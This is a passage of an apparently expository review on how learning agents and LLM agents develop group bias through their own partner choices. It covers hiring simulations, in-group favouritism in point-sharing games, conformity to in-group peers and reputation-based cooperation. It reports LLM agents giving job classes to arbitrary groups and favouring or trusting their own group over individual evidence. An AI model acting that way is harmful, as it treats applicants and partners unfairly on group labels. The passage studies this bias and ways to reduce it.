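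The agent starts by considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, so it expects each group to help half the time. One success raises its expectation for that group to 67%, and a second raises it to 75%, while the untried groups remain at 50%. If the other three groups are untried, the chance that the agent returns to a group after *s* successes and no failures is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 4), which is 40% after one success and 75% after eight. If its only attempt with the group failed, the chance is 10%.

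Nearly every choice succeeds, so the agent seldom has a reason to try another group. It ends up judging one group accurately and underestimating the others. Its choices are sensible because its goal is to get as much help as possible, and accurate estimates of groups it doesn't need wouldn't serve that goal. Simulated agents that met the groups at random judged all four more accurately. When the groups actually differed, with success rates of 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, Thompson sampling led agents to the best one.

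Bai and colleagues then ran the same test on people. Participants visited a fictional city with four invented groups and earned a cent whenever the person they asked helped them. Some participants chose whom to ask, and the program chose at random for the others. Afterwards, everyone estimated how often out of 100 each group would help. The true figure was 90 for all four. The table gives the average estimates from the best-rated group to the worst.

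| | People who chose | People who met groups at random |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 86, 67, 57, 42 | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| Second experiment | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

Some of the spread in both columns comes from luck, since ten random meetings with each group won't all go equally well. In the first experiment, with about 50 people in each condition, choosing widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 27 points. In the second, with about 500 in each, it widened the gap by only 10. The effect is real, but 10 points is probably the better estimate of its size.

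The second experiment also separated the effect of choosing from the effect of seeing the results. Some participants only watched another person's choices and their results. Their estimates ran from 89 down to 54, a slightly wider gap than among the participants who chose. Seeing a skewed sample is therefore enough to create the false impression.

None of the participants belonged to any of the four groups, and which group they came to prefer depended on early luck. This process can turn people against a group, but it gives them no particular reason to prefer their own.

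### Language models that hire by group

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave a similar task to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The model acts as a hiring consultant in the same fictional city and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. For each vacancy it picks one of four applicants, one from each group, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The model chooses employees from a population it doesn't belong to.

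The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers use a stratification index to measure how far a model reserves each class for particular groups. A group scores 0 if its hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if they are split equally between two, and 2 if they are all in one. The index is the average of the groups' scores. Fair random hiring gives about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group are rarely spread evenly.

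Human participants scored 0.84. The most recent models in the study averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on a standard test of social bias, which asks isolated questions about existing stereotypes, tended to do worse here. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the upward trend is a better guide to current systems than the scores themselves.

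Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more precise conclusions from past results, and so return to whichever group succeeded before. The game doesn't reward them for doing otherwise, because any way of hiring earns 36 successes out of 40 on average. A model that gives all the doctors' jobs to one group does as well as one that treats the groups equally. Ignoring individuals lowered the learner's own reward in the boat race, but in this game only the applicants can lose out.

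Two checks count against the idea that the models brought these associations from their training data, for instance because one invented name sounded more like a doctor's. The links between groups and jobs varied between runs about as much as they did between people. When Wu and colleagues gave models one vacancy at a time, with no past results to learn from, the combined choices scored between 0.03 and 0.23 on the stratification index.

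The second check is less reassuring than it looks, because Wu and colleagues combined 400 hires but compared the scores with 0.25, the figure for 40 random hires. For 400, random hiring would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4, when it answered without reasoning first, had the highest score on this check and the most consistent links across runs, so some of its very high stratification probably came from associations it already had. For most of the other models, the scores are low enough that learning within the game remains the better explanation.

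### Remedies

Wu and colleagues tried many ways to reduce the bias. Asking a model to write out its reasoning lowered stratification in most of the recent models, but the drop was often small enough that it could be due to chance. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made a clear difference in only one of the four models tested, and that model still scored 0.91. More random wording apparently doesn't substitute for deliberately trying partners from other groups.

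Making success rare worked better. When applicants succeeded only 10% of the time, GPT-4o's hiring was close to random. This fits Bai and colleagues' account, since an agent whose choices keep failing has to keep trying alternatives. But such a high failure rate isn't a practical way to make hiring fairer. With more realistic success rates, between 6% and 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's score rose back to 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned first.

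In another version, the researchers gave models more information about each person. The models chose which refugees to settle in Canadian cities, and the refugees came from very small ethnic groups in Russia.

| Information added | Average fall in stratification |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

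Extra details helped even when they were clearly irrelevant, such as a tattoo. None of the details predicted success, so a model that relied less on ethnicity may simply have been attributing the same chance results to age or education. The index would then fall without the model's judgments becoming more accurate. An older refugee might lose a place because of age, with as little justification as there had been for rejecting someone because of their group.

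Wu and colleagues told models to be fair, described them as valuing equality, or said that the city valued diversity, but each approach helped only some of the time. A bonus for variety worked far better. A model earned an extra point the first time it hired from a group for a given class of job, an extra half point the second time, a third of a point the third time, and so on. Almost every model then spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would, although Google's Gemini remained biased.

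The size of the bonus helps explain its success. With ten vacancies in a class, hiring from one group every time earns a total bonus of about 2.9 points, while spreading the hires as evenly as possible earns about 6.7. Since the groups are equally good, the model can earn the larger bonus without hiring worse candidates.

But the bonus can do harm if the groups really differ, because it rewards variety whether or not the model still has something to learn. Suppose one group succeeds 90% of the time in a class of job and the others 10%. A fifth hire from the better group is worth 1.1 (0.9 plus a bonus of 0.2), the same as a first hire from a worse group (0.1 plus a bonus of 1). From the sixth hire on, the bonus favours applicants who will probably fail. Wu and colleagues found that the bonus could lower the success rate in a game where each group was suited to one class of job.

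Assigning some early meetings at random is a more direct remedy, because it gives the learner the evidence it lacks and can end once it has done so. In the example of two groups that each cooperate 70% of the time, a learner that meets each group once has a 42% chance of estimating one group's cooperation rate at 100% and the other's at 0%. After ten meetings with each, the chance that its estimates differ by at least 30 percentage points is about 22%. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, people who met groups at random still saw differences between them, but smaller ones.

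Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest less biased training communities and more careful evaluation of partners. Their results support the first suggestion more strongly. Agents used colour less when they had memory or longer episodes, but even agents with both didn't choose partners by behaviour. The researchers also note that a programmer could design agents to ignore colour, but would first have to know that colour was what they should ignore.

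### When every agent is learning

These experiments do not show whether a population of learners would come to favour their own groups. In the boat race, only one agent learned at a time. Anastassacos and colleagues let every agent learn and choose partners by their individual records, but gave the agents no colours or other group markers. Whether group preference develops may depend on how agents of different colours meet and how agents respond to being avoided.

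Suppose agents must deal with neighbours of their own colour but can avoid the other colour. Both colours cooperate 70% of the time. An agent that starts with a bad impression of its own colour will keep meeting its neighbours and correct the mistake, but one that starts with a bad impression of the other colour can stay away and never find out it was wrong. By the earlier calculation, agents of both colours would, on average, estimate their own colour's cooperation rate at 70% and the other's at 49%.

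Purple agents would choose purple partners and teal agents would choose teal ones, even though no agent valued its own colour and the two groups behaved identically. This would still be statistical discrimination, based on evidence distorted by the agents' own choices. Without the compulsory meetings, a purple agent would be as likely to end up avoiding purple as teal, so agents overall would not tend to favour their own group.

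The avoided agents may also change their behaviour. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* studies agents that choose partners by reputation. Once enough of them prefer the same reputations, the others come under pressure to earn those reputations. An agent can't change its colour, however. Suppose most agents have learned to pick purple partners and ignore what individual teal agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a teal agent that cooperates gives up 1 in every game and gets no extra games in return, so it will probably learn to defect.

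The belief that purple agents cooperate more would then be true, even if it began as an accident. Teal agents would have the same reason as everyone else to look for purple partners, so the belief wouldn't produce a preference for one's own group either. It would also be harder to undo than a false belief, because agents who met teal partners at random would find that they do defect. Teal agents would have no reason to change until others began to choose among them by their individual records.

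## In-group preference and partner choice among language-model agents

The learners in the boat race had no preference between purple and teal partners until they had rowed with both. But a large language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before it interacts with another agent, and people in that writing often favour their own group. When a population of such models divides into groups, its in-group bias may therefore have come from the training text rather than from interactions between the agents.

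Measuring favouritism before and after agents interact can separate the bias they brought with them from the bias they developed through interaction. If agents see group labels but know nothing about anyone's behaviour, any favouritism they show is bias they brought with them. Any increase after they interact comes from that experience. The separation is incomplete because training also shapes how a model reacts to experience. For example, a model may have learned from novels and news reports that people repay loyalty to a group.

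### When giving costs something

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, made this comparison with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each society usually had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. Each agent then divided points between two candidates in a series of separate decisions. Chen assigned both the groups and the candidates, so agents in this part of the study chose how much to give but not whom to deal with.

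Earlier tests of this kind made the agent give away all its points, so it lost nothing by favouring its own group. Chen compared that version with one where agents could keep points. The table shows favouritism, measured as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus those it gave to the other candidate. "Label" is the effect of seeing group names without any history, and "history" is the additional effect of the ten rounds.

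| Model | Label, giving is free | Label, giving is costly | History, giving is free | History, giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when agents could not keep points. The median effect for these models fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points. History then became the main source of favouritism, adding between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. When agents could not keep points, history often added little because they already gave most of the points to their own group based on the label alone.

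Much of the original label effect seems to come from the task setup. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini, more than half of the free divisions gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way reduced this to a quarter, and letting them keep points reduced it to zero. The remaining effect of about 2 points is the best estimate of these models' own bias, and the newest models in the table show almost none.

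### Following what the group does

Chen then replaced the ten real rounds with invented histories to control what agents had seen. In these tests, agents could keep points. Chen hid the labels, but agents could still recognise the candidates by name.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Insider was stingy, outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
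| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. An agent with a fixed preference for its own group wouldn't reverse like this. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe.

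Reciprocity could also explain part of the reversal. If an agent's own group gives mostly to outsiders, the agent has received little from its group and has less to repay. But when Chen showed agents only the gifts they had given, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by about 4.5 to 8 points. Neither reciprocity nor conformity to other agents can explain this preference. These models were apparently continuing a pattern in their own log.

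The last column resembles the test described at the start, which involved an orange agent with a good record. In this history, each group favoured its own members, but the insider the agent could give to had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. Eleven OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the insider. The label still affected some of the eleven. GPT-4.1 favoured the outsider by 1.6 points when Chen hid the labels and the insider by 0.5 when they were visible.

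After a real history, most models also favoured strangers with no record who carried their group's label. This meets the definition of an in-group preference, but the preference lasts only while the group is seen to favour itself. It isn't statistical discrimination in the ordinary sense, because a one-off gift brings no return, so the agent has no material reason to predict how the stranger will behave.

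In the societies with real histories, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents saw only even splits and kept making them. When given an invented history of favouritism, the same model favoured its own group by more than 5 points. A population of such agents could therefore remain impartial or divided, depending on how it began.

### Whom agents believe

Agents may also trust members of their own group more. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The researchers assigned the peers and their labels, so the models did not choose their partners. When the peers had no labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows the rates with labels.

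| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

An in-group majority raised conformity to 16.7% on average across the three kinds of group. In the human experiment that inspired the study, the rise was much larger, from 32% to 58%. The models reacted more strongly against outsiders, and conformity fell to 7.6% on average. The rise for majorities from the model's own family and the fall for human majorities were not statistically significant.

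The lack of a significant family effect depends on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which followed the majority 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. When this model is excluded, the increase in following same-family majorities is significant, but excluding an outlier after seeing the results provides only weak evidence of an effect. The evidence that models discount GPT peers is stronger.

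Because the peers in this test were always wrong, distrust of outsiders made the models more accurate. It would make them less accurate when outsiders were right. When Soffer and colleagues added one correct peer from the other group to an in-group majority that was wrong, conformity to the majority's answer rose to 21.4%.

Most of the bias disappeared when models reasoned before answering. They then followed an unlabelled majority 6.7% of the time, an in-group majority 8.1% and an out-group majority 5.6%. Neither the in-group nor the out-group average differed significantly from the unlabelled average. A small effect remained for the meaningless blue and green groups.

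Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, studied agents that each played a described person, or persona. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B first answered a question alone, then saw answers from two assigned peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. When both peers were wrong, agents that had first answered correctly were more likely to adopt the similar peer's error than the other peer's. This gap grew as the difference in similarity increased.

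Hiding the personas brought the gap close to zero, so the descriptions rather than the quality of the answers caused it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer. Lei and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-4o, and the most effective was telling it to judge arguments only on their logic. But a model playing a particular person may favour similar people because it predicts that the person would. The experiment is therefore better evidence about simulated people than about agents without personas.

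### Choosing whom to talk to

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave agents some choice of partner. They put 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families into two games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove one agent at a time until only a few remained. All the agents succeeded or failed together, and none gained from supporting its own family.

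In every round, each agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice, who could not refuse them. The researchers linked a sender to a recipient when the recipient's next vote matched the sender's, and looked for clusters in the resulting network. Their score is about 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the labels and 1 if they match them exactly. The ranges below cover groups of different sizes, with equal and unequal numbers from each family.

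| What agents saw | Electing a leader | Removing agents |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The scores in the first row compare the clusters with the agents' true families, and they are so low that agents can't have been grouping by recognising their own family's writing style. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels, the clusters followed the false labels much more closely than the true families. Clusters also formed around colour names, so the reputation of particular companies' models can't be the only cause.

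The labels also reduced cooperation. On average, labelled groups succeeded 81% of the time and unlabelled groups 96%, and the labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). The success rate fell most in the removal game with 12 agents, where it was 39% lower with labels than without.

The agents could choose their contacts in every condition, so the experiment shows the effect of labels when agents have this choice, but not the effect of the choice itself. It also does not establish whether the agents preferred their own group. A large group that has to agree on one member, with no reason to pick anyone in particular, needs a starting point, and a label is an obvious one. In the removal game, the target number of survivors equalled the size of the smallest family, so keeping one family and removing the rest was a natural plan. If each family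 planned to keep itself, the group would split even if no agent valued its own label.

The researchers also had groups elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question would count as the group's. Clusters again followed the labels, and labelled groups were about 10% less likely to succeed. The label therefore influenced whose votes agents adopted even when the question had a correct answer, although these groups still had to elect someone.

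### Choosing links and dropping them

*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) tested the choice of contacts more directly, by having models choose new links in real social networks. In a 769-member Caltech network, for example, each choice was among 15 candidates. Similarity to the candidate was the strongest influence overall, ahead of the candidate's popularity and the number of shared contacts. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. They played no game, so the study can't show whether their choices helped them cooperate. They may also have been reproducing what they had read about human friendships.

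Popularity can also strongly affect which partners agents choose. Zhang (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let 100 agents choose collaborators and found that types of agent that were already prominent attracted still more links. This sometimes made weaker models central, so free choice doesn't guarantee that agents find the most capable partners. Strengthening the effect of popularity improved the group's performance when the central agents were the stronger ones, and weakening it helped when they weren't.

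Social dilemmas are a better test of cooperation. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents started with a dollar each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, agents could keep, drop or add links based on what the other agent had just done.

When all eight agents ran the same model, populations of cooperative models (Mistral and Llama 3) tended to gain links, while those of less cooperative models such as Gemma 3 lost them. In mixed populations, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi-3 at most 37%. Yet agents in one kind of mixed network ended with an average of 6.5 out of seven possible links. Only two of the network's 28 possible links were missing, so the defectors can't have been isolated from the cooperators.

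Fardnia and colleagues didn't run the game with fixed links, so the experiment can't show that letting agents choose partners raised cooperation. The instructions clearly affected cooperation. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise their own. The last figure is surprising, since defecting saves money in any single round. Perhaps the agents expected to keep their neighbours by cooperating, or misunderstood the incentives.

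The strongest evidence that choice can raise cooperation comes from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The agents in this study describe and score one another's reputations, gossip about partners, and decide whom to stay connected to. An agent that hears bad gossip about a past partner can drop the link. The researchers tested this system in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game. Cooperation lasted in all three with the system but collapsed without it. When the system was in place, agents with good reputations also formed tight clusters, and exploiters became isolated.

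This is assortment by behaviour, since the clusters formed around reputations rather than group labels. The comparison combines the effects of reputation, gossip and choice, but Ren and colleagues also report that removing any one of them lowered cooperation and sometimes destroyed it. The components probably depend on one another, because agents need information to know whom to avoid, and reputations are of limited use if they can't avoid anyone. Unlike people, these agents preferred to share good news about others, which might slow the isolation of exploiters.

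Some models may respond less to the prospect of keeping a partner than the reinforcement learners described earlier. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared how open-source models and people played with fixed or constantly changing partners. People cooperated considerably more with fixed partners. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. A threat to leave would have little effect on such a model, though leaving could still separate cooperators from defectors.

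### Changing groups

Chen also let agents leave their groups. In societies with a rich, a middling and a poor group, every agent received an offer to move for free and keep its wealth. Eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. Agents usually said they stayed because members of their group had returned their support.

GPT-4o mini always accepted an invitation from the richest other group and GPT-4o did so 93% of the time, but six models accepted at most 3% of the time. Those six were among the models that most strongly favoured their own groups after a shared history.

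Bad treatment was a much stronger reason to leave. In another experiment, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five invented rounds while the others went along with them. The agent had to give up 3 of its 10 points to leave. On 14 of the 15 models, at least 92% of the targeted agents left. On 13 models, no agent left in the comparison without mistreatment. This resembles the rule of leaving a partner that defects, applied to a whole group.

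Chen then examined how agents divided points after moving to a new group. Agents on 14 models favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one, but some still gave generously to former companions who had treated them well. Chen did not compare total cooperation with and without the freedom to move, so we learn more from these results about loyalty and sorting than about cooperation.

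### Choosing between human and AI offers

If agents treated all AI systems as their group, preferring AI partners to human ones would be another kind of in-group preference. The closest evidence is about choosing between product descriptions rather than partners. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to recommend one of two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently preferred the machine-written description, including when a different model had written it.

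The models may simply like the style, without any idea of who the author is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses these results and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. This fits a shared taste better than it fits each model favouring its own writing, but it doesn't settle whether models favour AI authors as such. Researchers could test this by showing models the same description twice, attributed once to a person and once to an AI.

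A preference for the style of model-written text could be enough to make agents deal mainly with other models or their users, even if they never set out to. If agents choose suppliers by their written offers, people who write their own may lose business to those who use a model.

### Selection over generations

Unlike these experiments, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) let successful agents replace unsuccessful ones, in populations of 12. Each round randomly paired every agent with one it hadn't met before, and one of the two could give the other some of its resources. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The donor could see what the recipient had last given to another agent, and what that agent had given before that. Agents could give less to selfish recipients but couldn't choose their partners.

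After 12 rounds, the richer half of each generation survived. New agents replaced the rest, and each wrote a strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, average resources rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell for GPT-4o. The Claude populations became cooperative in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests a threshold like the one in the Stag Hunt, though five runs are too few to establish it.

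The strategies also became more precise about whom to reward. A typical first-generation Claude agent started by giving 40% and then used a simple average of earlier gifts. A typical tenth-generation agent started at 62%, gave most weight to the recipient's own last gift, and had a separate rule for recipients that had given very little. This was a preference for generous individuals, since the experiment had no groups.

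Selection may not have caused all of this change. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model makes every strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, the population will become more generous even if survival is random.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the control needed to detect this. Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their instructions. Agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. When wrong answers were expensive, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When agents paid for each token, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less made more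 mistakes.

In the control, agents were replaced and copied at random, yet accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough that studies of cooperation should include the same control. The fall in accuracy under selection also shows that selection can change a trait that nobody rewards or punishes. In-group preference could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany something that was rewarded, though Pilgrim and colleagues had no groups in their market.

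Other work applies selection to cooperation more directly. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents imitate one another's strategies, and larger penalties for those who are punished lead the population to cooperate. But the model followed its assigned strategy every time, so the result mostly confirms the mathematical theory behind the simulation. *CoopEval* (2026) compares arrangements such as contracts and mediators in mixed populations of models. Contracts worked better at first because GPT-4o and Qwen-30B often failed to hand their decision to the mediator the group had chosen. After evolutionary pressure, the two arrangements performed about equally well, probably because models that failed to delegate had become rarer.

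In these experiments, selection changed how generous agents were or which models made up the population. No one has yet tested whether it would make agents favour their own group. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a suitable next step, which is to divide the agents into groups whose members often meet each other but rarely meet outsiders. Such a study would need one version with random survival and another in which agents could choose their partners.

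### How far the results can be trusted

A language model's training data may include the classic experiments in which people favour their own group even when the grouping is meaningless, so the model may just repeat the expected result. Chen reports Barrie and Törnberg's argument that apparently emergent behaviour among such agents can't be distinguished from this kind of repetition. The reversal in Chen's study is good evidence against the claim that models repeat the textbook result, since a model doing so would not favour the other group. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that models continue whatever pattern they find in a prompt, and the histories that contained only an agent's own gifts suggest that they often do.

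The sensitivity to wording is a stronger objection. When Chen rewrote the task in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. For the nine stronger OpenAI models, it stayed above 2 points under all four wordings. The effect therefore seems real for those models, but its size is uncertain. Designers can also use this sensitivity to reduce bias, since hiding labels or asking for reasoning removed much of it in the other experiments.

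Most of the populations are small, and it is hard to predict how the results would change in larger ones. The effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 5.95 points with two agents per group to 3.49 with nine, perhaps because group membership was harder to track. When Del Giudice and colleagues had groups elect a leader, clusters followed the labels less closely among 25 agents than among nine. Yet the labels reduced the success rate by 15% in the larger groups, where more agents had to agree, and by only 4% in the smaller ones.

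Newer models have already replaced many of those tested, including all three that Vallinder and Hughes used, but the newer ones aren't always less biased. GPT-5.6 Terra favoured its group more than GPT-4.1 mini did, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took no side until they saw others take one. The tendency to copy a group's behaviour is therefore more likely to persist than any particular score. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception, because it copied its group's generosity to outsiders but very little of the group's favouritism towards insiders.
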